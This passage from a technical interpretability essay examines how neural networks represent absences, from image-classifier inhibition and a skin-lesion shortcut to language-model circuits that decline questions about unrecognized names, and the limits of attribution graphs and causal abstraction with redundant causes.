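Here $s_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $t$ is the original class. The first term falls as another class overtakes $t$, until that class leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, to penalize results that look unnatural.

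*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. A pertinent negative is therefore what the dependence test finds when the only changes allowed are small additions to the input.

That restriction requires a way to tell additions from deletions. The images of digits have a black background with the value 0, which Dhurandhar and colleagues treat as no signal. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that black pixels can carry meaning in natural images, so we can't tell whether a classifier relies on their presence or on the absence of something else.

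Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using a color image's most prominent pixel value as its "no signal" value. A later paper from the same group, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that the right value is unclear. For example, brightening a dark object on a light background "adds" signal until the object disappears. The revised method instead measures attributes such as glasses or a smile, and penalizes any change that reduces one of them. This makes more sense for photos, but what counts as an absence now depends on which attributes the researchers measure.

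The early evidence for pertinent negatives was also thin. In *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted about 95% of the pertinent negatives, but a NeurIPS reviewer remarked that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm showed them.

### How a network encodes an absence

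Hesse and colleagues define absences for individual neurons, so the final classification doesn't have to change. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in an image and 0 if it is not, and let $x$ be the rest of the image. A neuron with activation $f_j$ encodes the absence of the concept in the context $x$ if

$$f_j([x,\, C=1]) < f_j([x,\, C=0]).$$

A network needs two things to build such a neuron: a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, and another source of activation. In the simplest case,

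$$h = \max(0,\; p - wC),$$

where $w$ is positive and $p$ is the activation from elsewhere. If $p$ and $w$ are both 1, the neuron is on when the concept is missing and off when it is present. If $p$ is 0, the neuron is off either way and the negative weight has no effect.

The other source can be a bias, an average over the previous layer, or a second concept that the neuron responds to. Fruit flies have neurons of the last kind. Rightward motion excites them, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in both directions, so these neurons respond differently to it than to something moving only to the right.

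Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels in combinations of red and blue, on a black background. The network had one output for "green" and one for "no green". Red and blue pixels raised the "no green" output. This output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel, and inserting one lowered the average to −0.11.

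We can rescale these numbers so that each of the roughly ten other pixels adds 1. The green pixel then subtracts 15, which lowers the total from 10 to −5. The network has no biases and adds up the pixels' contributions separately, so a completely black image would score 0 on both outputs, although it contains no green. An image with 20 other pixels and a green one would score about +5 for "no green". So the output compares the amount of green with the amount of everything else, rather than detecting the absence of green as such. This works because the amount of everything else hardly varied in training.

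### Why standard explanations miss absences

Attribution methods give each part of the input a share of the credit for an output. Hesse and colleagues use one called Integrated Gradients, which compares the image with a black one. The attribution of input value $x_i$ is

$$A_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

If a pixel contains no green, its green value $x_i$ and the attribution for that value are both 0, no matter how much a green pixel there would have lowered the output. The red and blue pixels get all the credit for the absence of green. Similarly, if a photo shows grass where a spaniel's snout might have been, the grass gets any credit for the snout's absence.

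Feature visualization has a similar problem. It searches for the inputs that most activate a neuron, and if a concept inhibits that neuron, those inputs do not contain the concept.

Hesse and colleagues propose a remedy for each method. In non-target attribution, we attribute the score for one class on images of *other* classes. When we attribute the "no green" score on an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a strongly negative value. For feature visualization, we search for the input that *minimizes* the neuron's value before the activation function. The activation function sets every negative value to 0, so its output wouldn't let us distinguish a concept that inhibits the neuron from one that has no effect on it.

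A negative attribution doesn't guarantee that the concept inhibits the neuron, because attributions can be noisy. In a larger network, the average negative attribution was 178 on images chosen because they contained inhibiting patches and 112 on random images, some of which may also have contained inhibiting concepts. For the small network, the researchers checked the result directly by inserting a green pixel into images that had none. The average negative attribution for "no green" rose from 0 to 10.4.

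### Pasting patches into photos

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in three realistic classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Two of them, VGG19 and ResNet-50, are convolutional networks, whose channels each apply the same calculation at every position in the image. The third, ViT-B/16, is a transformer for images. For each channel or neuron near the end of the network, they took the 100 photos that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each. The table gives the average activation for each kind of patch.

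| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the patches found by minimization lowered the average activation by about two-thirds, while random patches lowered it by a tenth. Covering a corner and adding an unnatural edge therefore explain little of the drop. The transformer's results are not comparable with the others. Its usual summary of the image hardly changed when patches were added, so the researchers instead used the lowest activation among the pieces of the image, and the effect was much smaller.

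They also tested Mu and Andreas's earlier method, which describes neurons with logical formulas that can contain "not". When the concept that followed "not" was pasted in, VGG19's activation was 2.51, only slightly below the 2.53 for a random patch. Such a formula describes where a neuron is active in a set of images. For example, a neuron can be inactive wherever there is water without water suppressing it.

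Inhibition seems to be almost universal in these networks, but this is weak evidence that they learned to use absences during training. The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. However, the researchers chose each channel's patches from a large collection because they gave that channel its lowest values. A network with random weights would probably also have many inhibited channels, since about half of its weights would be negative.

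For each photo that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the photo's border. This changed the classification of 84% of the photos, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal is also evidence *for* that animal. When the researchers prevented the patches from increasing any neuron's activation, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%, so most of the original difference can't be credited to absences. They consider the small but real effect that remains a conservative estimate, since they chose the patches using only one channel.

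They also looked at what inhibits the channels that matter most for a class. Several channels respond to features of one breed or species and are inhibited by features of a closely related one, as with the Border collie and the Leonberger. We would expect this if training produced the inhibition because it helps separate similar classes. However, the paper illustrates the pattern with three channels, and for each one the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make the illustration clearer.

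### Skin lesions and colored patches

A popular collection of skin-lesion images contains a shortcut for classifiers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, found colored calibration patches in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They trained a classifier on these images and then inserted patches into images of malignant lesions. The share of malignant lesions it detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

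Hesse and colleagues built a stronger version of this bias by putting a synthetic patch in every benign training image. Suppose a classifier computes a benign score $b$ and a malignant score $m$, and the higher score determines its answer. It can learn to add 2 to $b$ when the patch is present, which makes the patch's presence evidence for "benign", or to subtract 2 from $m$, which makes the patch's absence evidence for "malignant". Either way, the patch raises $b - m$ by 2, so the two shortcuts give the same answer.

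The usual remedy penalizes the classifier during training for any attribution of the benign score to the patch. This leaves the second shortcut available. After this training, the patch still had a negative attribution for the malignant score. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalized both attributions:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,\big(|A_b| + |A_m|\big),$$

where $A_b$ and $A_m$ are the attributions of the two scores within the patch. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over five training runs, when the patches appeared only in malignant images, and when there were no patches at all.

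| Training | Malignant, with patch | Benign, no patch | Average with no patches in either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on presence | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Trained on data without patches | not reported | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The second penalty clearly helps. It also helped in a transformer and when only half of the training images had the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, because its average on images without patches equals that of a classifier trained without the bias.

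That conclusion is too strong, because the corrected classifier still misses more than half of the malignant lesions that have a patch. Despite the equal averages, the classifiers also make different errors on images without patches. The corrected classifier gets about 74% of benign lesions and 88% of malignant ones right, compared with about 84% and 77% for the classifier trained without the bias. The corrected classifier therefore labels more lesions malignant when there is no patch, as it would if it still relied somewhat on the patch's absence.

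Some of the remaining errors may have a different cause. Nauta and colleagues replaced the patches in their training images with generated skin and trained a new classifier, which could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Inserting patches into malignant images still lowered its detection rate from 0.839 to 0.512. Filling the same areas with generated skin had little effect, so the patches were not simply covering useful information. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be unreliable on patches because it never saw any in training. Patches on malignant lesions could have caused errors in Hesse and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

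### Which absences count?

Under Hesse and colleagues' definition, a neuron encodes the absence of anything that would lower its activation, even slightly. A concept can be any group of input patterns with the same effect on the neuron, whether or not we have a word for it. The definition therefore counts every inhibiting concept missing from a photo, which is too many absences, as with the dependence test in general. Even the green-pixel network encodes an irrelevant absence. Red pixels lower its "green" output, so this output encodes the absence of red, although red pixels are equally common in both classes.

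Dhurandhar and colleagues avoid long lists of pertinent negatives by reporting only the smallest addition that changes the classifier's answer, usually to the most similar class. They note that very different classes, such as a microwave and an airplane, probably have so many pertinent negatives that listing them would overwhelm the user.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, restrict the images under consideration instead. Their example is a classifier that looks at a brain scan and answers "no tumor". On Halpern's definition of explanation, a set of pixel values explains this answer if two conditions hold with high probability:

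- Setting those pixels to those values gives "no tumor", whatever the rest of the scan looks like.
- At least one of those pixels belongs to a minimal set whose values we could change to get "tumor".

Tumors are rare, so among scans of the general population a single pixel could pass as an explanation for "no tumor". Nearly every scan with that pixel value is labeled "no tumor" anyway, and changing the pixel along with enough others would produce a tumor. Chockler and Halpern therefore consider only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumor, and require probabilities very close to 1. An explanation then has to cover all the likely tumor sites. A researcher can also restrict the scans to those that vary only in the most suspicious regions, much as a radiologist would discuss those regions and ignore the rest. The choice of images thus determines which differences the explanation has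 to account for, as the choice of corrupted prompt does in activation patching.

Most existing tools rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. Chockler and Halpern point out that this fails for "no tumor", because a tumor could be anywhere and no pixel is more important than another. If we know the minimum size of a tumor, we can explain its absence more simply and entirely by what is present, using a net of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumor to fit between them.

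In models that take both an image and text, the text can narrow the list of relevant absences. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues found neurons with a distinctive activation pattern when the text names something the image doesn't show. These neurons track only the absence of things the text mentions.

### Absence or default?

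A skeptic could describe all these results without treating absences as causes. Suppose a score is $b - wC$, where $b$ is a constant and $C$ is again 1 if the concept is present. We can rewrite it as

$$b - wC = (b - w) + w(1 - C).$$

With $b = 3$ and $w = 2$, the score is 3 when the concept is missing. On the left side of the equation, the default is 3, which the concept would lower, and the concept's absence contributes nothing. On the right side, the default is 1 and the absence contributes 2. The two sides are equal for every value of $C$, so no experiment on the score can determine which description is right.

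The first description suits the green-pixel network better, because all the activation of the "no green" output comes from red and blue pixels present in the image. In Hall's terms, those pixels produce the activation, which merely depends on the absence of green. The case also fits Dowe's definition of quasi-causation, since an actual process raised the output and a green pixel would have interfered with that process.

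Switching to this description would not make the skin-lesion problem easier to fix, because "malignant unless there is a patch" and "the absence of a patch is evidence of malignancy" describe the same classifier. Either way, a developer has to reduce the patch's effect on the malignant score.

But describing the cause as an absence does help explain where the default came from. The classifier trained on biased images without any correction labeled 96% of benign lesions malignant when they had no patch, compared with 16% for the classifier trained without the bias. The biased classifier learned to default to malignant because every lesion without a patch in its training data was malignant.

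## Language model behavior that occurs unless suppressed

A chatbot asked about an obscure person may reply that it doesn't know. We naturally explain this by an absence, saying that the model declined because it did not recognize the name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model declines by default and that recognizing a name suppresses this default.

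### The default-declining circuit

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no record of such a person. To see why, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that imitates Claude's MLPs with 30 million learned features. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept, and only a few are active on any prompt.

Features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, but "can't answer" features promoted the apology and outweighed them. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, because they receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something inhibits them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited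 both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

Fine-tuning appears to have created this default. Without the conversation format, the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

A toy version of the circuit makes the cases easier to compare. Let K be the activity of the known-entity and known-answer features, U that of the "unknown name" features and D that of the "can't answer" features. For a question that contains a name, let

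$$U = \max(0,\; 1 - K), \qquad D = \max(0,\; 1 + 0.5\,U - 2K),$$

where the 1 in the second equation is the input from the conversation format. The model declines if D is at least 1. The numbers are invented, but the signs of the connections match those that Lindsey and colleagues found.

| Name and intervention | K | U | D | Toy circuit | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | answers | "Basketball" |
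| Batkin | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | declines | declines |
| Karpathy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | answers | gives a false answer |
| Batkin, K raised to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | answers | names a seemingly random sport |
| Karpathy, K lowered to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | declines | declines if the inhibition is strong enough |
| Jordan, K lowered to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | declines | sometimes gives a word like "Underspecified" |
| Jordan, U raised to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | answers | does not decline |

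The answer about Jordan is a case of double prevention, because the known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features that would otherwise prevent the answer. For Batkin, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, which are active by default.

The third case is a partly familiar name. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of them were active for Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model made up an answer for Batson too. The model gave a false answer about Karpathy because recognizing his name removed the obstacle to answering, and since it lacked the requested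 fact, it guessed a plausible title.

Lindsey and colleagues had not expected the result in the last row. One possible explanation, based on the toy circuit, is that the known-entity features still inhibit the "can't answer" features directly, whatever the "unknown name" features are doing. But they also had to change features by large amounts relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

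### Recognition features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between, which would include many half-familiar names.

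They then searched sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for a feature that detects unknown entities. They selected the features with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so that a feature that worked only for movies would not qualify. The selected unknown-entity feature was active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

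To test whether these features affect how often the model declines to answer, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream made the model decline almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often than usual. When they altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined far less often. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

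Recognition may also help produce the answer. In the same model, attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. If these directions have the same effect when they are active without intervention, recognition both suppresses an apology and helps the fact reach the output.

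The models therefore seem to represent a lack of recognition with active features. The "unknown name" features in Claude are encoded absences, like those Hesse and colleagues found in image classifiers, because recognition inhibits them. The evidence for Gemma is less complete, because a feature that is active on unknown names could be responding to unusual spelling rather than to a lack of recognition.

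### Do the features matter at natural values?

Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the same two features matter at values that occur naturally. They first reproduced the steering effect in Gemma 2 2B. Steering raised the model's refusal rate on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

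They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the rate of declining by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Setting it to the value that steering reaches, which was higher than any natural value they observed, raised it by 12 points.

Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. The table shows the share of the natural difference in declining that each swap created or removed. The "directions" are average differences between activations on known and unknown names, calculated without an autoencoder.

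| What they swapped | Created by putting the unknown entity's value into the known question | Removed by putting the known entity's value into the unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 5% for the known-entity feature comes closest to a test of double prevention. If this feature were what kept Gemma from declining, giving it the value it has on an unknown name should make Gemma decline, but this hardly happened. Other features may also represent that a name is known, in which case they would still suppress declining after this one is changed. But the result does not support the claim that Gemma relies on this particular feature.

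A test with half-familiar names gave a similar result. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher on questions that used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than on questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name question into the alias question raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points.

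Llama's direction resembles an OR gate, since putting in the unknown entity's value is nearly enough to make the model decline, but taking that value out changes little. Redundancy or self-repair could explain why removal has so little effect. Gemma's direction is closer to an AND gate, since removing it affects whether the model declines, but it isn't enough by itself to make the model decline.

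*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters, the direction that detects invented entities was nearly perpendicular to the direction that steers the model's behavior. This is another reason not to infer a feature's role from what it detects.

### Is declining the default in other models?

Some models detect unfamiliar names and answer anyway. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked models in four families about real and invented Polish people and places. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones using the activations just before the answer. Three of those models, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, so they have no default refusal that would occur when a name is not recognized.

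The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time on real people but only 3% of the time on cities, so its default, if it has one, depends on the kind of question. Brzezinka steered this model along a direction for familiarity. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised the rate of declining on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" lowered the rate on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up biographies instead. Brzezinka applied the steering at every position during generation, and acknowledges that the experiment therefore does not show that the model's own familiarity signal drives declining.

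Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that the default is reversed in Qwen3-1.7B, which makes up an answer when nothing triggers declining. On this account, the omission explains the made-up answers rather than the refusals. The model declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended, and gave wrong answers to 402. One autoencoder feature promotes openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" and was active every time the model declined. Kazei searched all 32,768 features for one that similarly marks made-up answers and found only features for topic, phrasing and format. The search is limited because the autoencoder captures only about half of the variance in the activations.

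Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly. I don't think a rate like this can show which behavior is the default. Nearly all of these questions mention a year, so a late date could be activating the decision to decline each time. A better test would be to remove both the cue for declining and the signal of recognition and see what the model does.

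Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a third arrangement in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. Components in earlier layers favored answering, and later components counteracted this, often too weakly. On average, the answer logit was higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Multiplying the output of the components that favor declining by as much as 1,000 barely changed this rate.

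This looks like the reverse of Claude's circuit, but these questions had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information, so a model might recognize every name in them and still have no basis for an answer. The evidence from 2026 supports a link between familiarity and declining to answer in some models, but not a default shared by all models.

The structure that Lindsey and colleagues described also appears in an unrelated behavior. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features promoted the answer "No" by default. Different concepts activated different earlier features, which suppressed a shared set of gates, allowing the model to say "Yes". The base model lacked this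 circuit and claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials with no injected concept, so here too the default seems to come from later training.

### Why attribution graphs leave out inactive features

Lindsey and colleagues found the circuit with attribution graphs, which show how the active features of the replacement model lead to a particular output. With attention patterns held fixed, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

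$$a_s\, w_{st},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the weight of the connection. If $s$ is inactive, it contributes 0. If $t$ is inactive, the graph normally has no node for it and so cannot show what kept it inactive.

In the toy circuit, this hides the double prevention on both prompts. The graph for Jordan contains K but not D, so it omits the path by which K makes the answer possible. The graph for Batkin contains D but not K, so it shows what promoted the apology but not what could have prevented it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a general shortcoming of their method, which is that it doesn't show why a circuit did not activate.

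An inactive feature may have been suppressed, or it may have received too little input to become active. On the Jordan question, D receives 1 from the conversation format and −2 from K, so it is suppressed. The plain text about Batkin lacks the 1 from the conversation format, so D falls to 0.5 and the toy circuit doesn't decline, though nothing has suppressed D. In a real network, we can distinguish these cases by checking the positive and negative inputs separately, but we first have to know which inactive feature to examine.

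Researchers have repeated the method on open models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in August 2025 that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings. They describe an attribution graph as a trace of a single run, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The graphs also contain "error nodes", which represent the parts of the activations that the features fail to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and they often hide the important steps.

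### Finding the feature that was missing

The most direct remedy is a contrast prompt. Comparing the questions about Jordan and Batkin reveals features that are active on only one of them, and researchers can then trace what inhibits those features. Hesse and colleagues use a similar contrast in their non-target attribution. As in activation patching, the result depends on the comparison prompt. Comparing two unfamiliar names would not reveal the known-entity features, because neither prompt would activate them.

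We can also find suppressors by reading the weights, because a strong negative weight from K to D exists on every prompt, even those where D is inactive. *DifFRACT* (2026) used negative connections in this way to find a feature that suppresses dogs in an image generator. But its graphs start from active features, so a suppressor that keeps its target entirely inactive would be harder to find.

With 30 million features, most weights are irrelevant to any given answer, so we need to filter them. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together would discard the best suppressors, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. A negative weight shows only that one feature *can* suppress another. To find out whether it did so on a given prompt, we have to check whether the suppressor was active and whether its target would otherwise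 have been active.

The third remedy is to activate the missing feature and see whether the missing behavior appears. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to show that activating known-entity features can make the model answer a question about Batkin. This tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behavior, but does not explain why the feature was inactive. The result can also mislead if the injected value is far outside the natural range, so it would be better to take the value from a contrast prompt, as Che and Li did.

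Without a contrast prompt, a researcher could ablate the active features one at a time and list every inactive feature that then becomes active. On the Jordan question, this would find the "can't answer" features if a single known-entity feature were suppressing them. If several known-entity features were each enough to suppress them, the search would miss the "can't answer" features, just as single ablations miss redundant causes of an output.

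### "Because it did not recognize the name"

Suppose we say that Claude declined to answer about Batkin because it did not recognize the name. On a dependence account, this explanation is correct if Claude would have answered had it recognized the name. The experiment that raised K supports that conditional, though only for recognition signals stronger than those that normally occur.

On Hall's production account, K's inactivity can't have produced anything. The producers are the name, the conversation format, and the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features they activated. Someone who holds this view can keep the sentence by taking "did not recognize the name" to mean that the "unknown name" features were active. But those features were active only because K was inactive, so their activity still depends on an earlier absence.

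The two accounts identify different causes in the toy circuit. If we set U to 0 on the Batkin question, D falls from 1.5 to 1, which is still enough for the model to decline. So U helped produce the decision, but the decision does not depend on it. The decision does depend on K being inactive, which produced nothing. A researcher who wants to know what would make the model answer should examine K, while one who wants to know how the apology was produced should trace the path through U and D.

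Both accounts include the conversation format as a cause, since it supplies most of the input to D and the model would not have declined without it. People rarely mention the format because it is the same for every question, but whether to mention it depends on what is being compared. Claude declined for Batkin but not for Jordan because it recognized only Jordan's name. Failing to recognize Batkin's name does not explain why Claude declined where another model would have invented a sport, because the other model may not have recognized the name either.

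## Causal abstraction and redundant or missing causes

When we say that Claude declined because it did not recognize a name, we treat the activity of many features as a single yes-or-no variable. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a simplification is correct. Geiger and colleagues present the theory as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability in the 2025 journal version of their paper.

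### Matching a network to a simpler model

One of their examples is a task with four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. A simple model of the task has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and answers "true" when they are equal. A neural network trained on the task has only neurons, and its weights don't show whether it works the same way.

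To compare the two, we need an alignment. It assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of neurons or other components, and specifies which activations of the group count as which value. The groups can't overlap, and some components may belong to no group. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the simple model, $\tau$ the translation of the network's states into states of $H$, and $\omega$ the translation of interventions. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if

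$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers, where the subscript means "after the intervention". We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate its state, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the simple model predicts. We run the network on a base input, replace one group of activations with its values on a source input, and make the corresponding swap in the simple model. Suppose the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Each has one matching pair, so the answer to both is "false". But if we take the variable for the second pair from the source, both pairs count as matching, and the simple model predicts "true". If the network also answers "true",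 it is not just copying the source's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,\text{output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\,\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and therefore 6,561 pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that agrees with the simple model on all of them.

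Causal abstraction concerns a component's general role rather than what caused one output. An intervention that changes nothing supports a simple model if that model predicts no change. After establishing that the simple model fits, we can apply Halpern's definition to it and ask what caused a given answer, but the causes we identify can involve only the variables in that model.

Leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was *crimson* suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. But an explanation may need detail about redundant causes.

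### A fact stored twice

Mueller warns that overdetermination and preemption affect any method that intervenes where there are many possible simultaneous causes. Interchange interventions are such a method. Suppose that a network stores one yes-or-no fact F in two places, A and B, and answers "yes" if either says yes:

$$A = F, \qquad B = F, \qquad Y = \max(A, B).$$

The simple model has one intermediate variable, V, which equals F and is the model's answer. If we swap V, the answer should always be the source's value. The table shows the results of aligning V with A alone and with both copies.

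| Base | Source | Simple model | Network, A swapped | Network, A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | **yes** | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When V is aligned with A alone, the network matches the simple model in three of the four combinations. It fails when the value is yes in the base and no in the source, because B is still yes. When V is aligned with both copies, the network matches in all four. With ten copies, aligning V with nine of them would still produce a match in only three.

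The failure corresponds to noising, and the second row to denoising, so accuracy averages the two tests. It also includes two rows in which base and source match and nothing could go wrong. An unrelated component would get those two rows right, which is a score of 50%. If a share $p$ of inputs are "yes" and we draw base and source independently, A scores

$$1 - p(1 - p),$$

and an unrelated component scores $1 - 2p(1-p)$. When one input in ten is "yes", these are 91% and 82%. A single redundant copy never scores below 75%, so a researcher could easily accept it as an approximate match and not look for the other copy.

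### A backup that wakes when the first copy is silent

Now suppose that B becomes active only if the fact is true and A is silent:

$$B = \min(F,\, 1 - A), \qquad Y = \max(A, B).$$

In an ordinary run, A outputs yes whenever the fact is true, so B is always 0, which is a case of preemption. The table shows how many of the four combinations agree for each alignment.

| Component aligned with V | Two active copies | Primary and backup |
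|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| An unrelated component | 2 | 2 |

Aligning V with A alone fails for the same combination as before, but for a different reason. When we replace A's "yes" with "no", B becomes active and restores the answer. The joint alignment succeeds because it also sets B to its value from the source run, 0, which keeps B inactive. This has the same effect as freezing a backup.

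With the joint alignment, the answer depends on V in both networks. But the score is perfect whether B helped to produce the answer or did nothing. Some philosophers hold that when two events are redundant, the pair is a cause but neither event is a cause by itself. They would accept "V caused the answer" for the network with two active copies. For the network with a backup, the same sentence implies that B helped to produce an answer that A produced alone.

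The row for B alone does distinguish the networks, but in the second network B scores no better than an unrelated component. By the strict definition, B can't be aligned with V in that network, because an alignment has to specify what each activation means, and B's 0 would have to mean both "yes" and "no".

Interchange interventions use only activations that some input produces. No ordinary input activates B, so a swap never puts an active B into another run. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, which take an activation from a run that already contains a patch. We could run a "yes" input with A silenced, record B's activation of 1, and insert it into a "no" run. The answer would change to "yes", which would show that B can produce that answer.

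### What a second variable adds

The simple model can distinguish the two networks only if it has a variable for each copy. Let $V_1$ correspond to A and $V_2$ to B. In the duplicate model, both variables equal $F$. In the backup model, $V_1 = F$ and $V_2 = \min(F, 1 - V_1)$. Both models output $\max(V_1, V_2)$. Let $b$ be the fact's value on the base input, and let $s$ and $t$ be its values on two source inputs.

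| Swap | Duplicate model's answer | Backup model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ from $s$ | $\max(b, s)$ | $\max(b, s)$ |
| $V_2$ from $s$ | $\max(b, s)$ | $b$ |
| $V_1$ from $s$ and $V_2$ from $t$ | $\max(s, t)$ | $s$ |

Swapping $V_1$ alone cannot distinguish the models. They disagree when $V_2$ comes from a "yes" input and everything else comes from "no" inputs. The table covers 16 combinations, four for each of the first two rows and eight for the last. The duplicate model's answers match those of the network that has a backup on 13 of the 16 (81%), and the backup model's match on all 16.

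Under Halpern's definition, the cause on a "yes" input is then the pair in the duplicate model and $V_1$ alone in the backup model.

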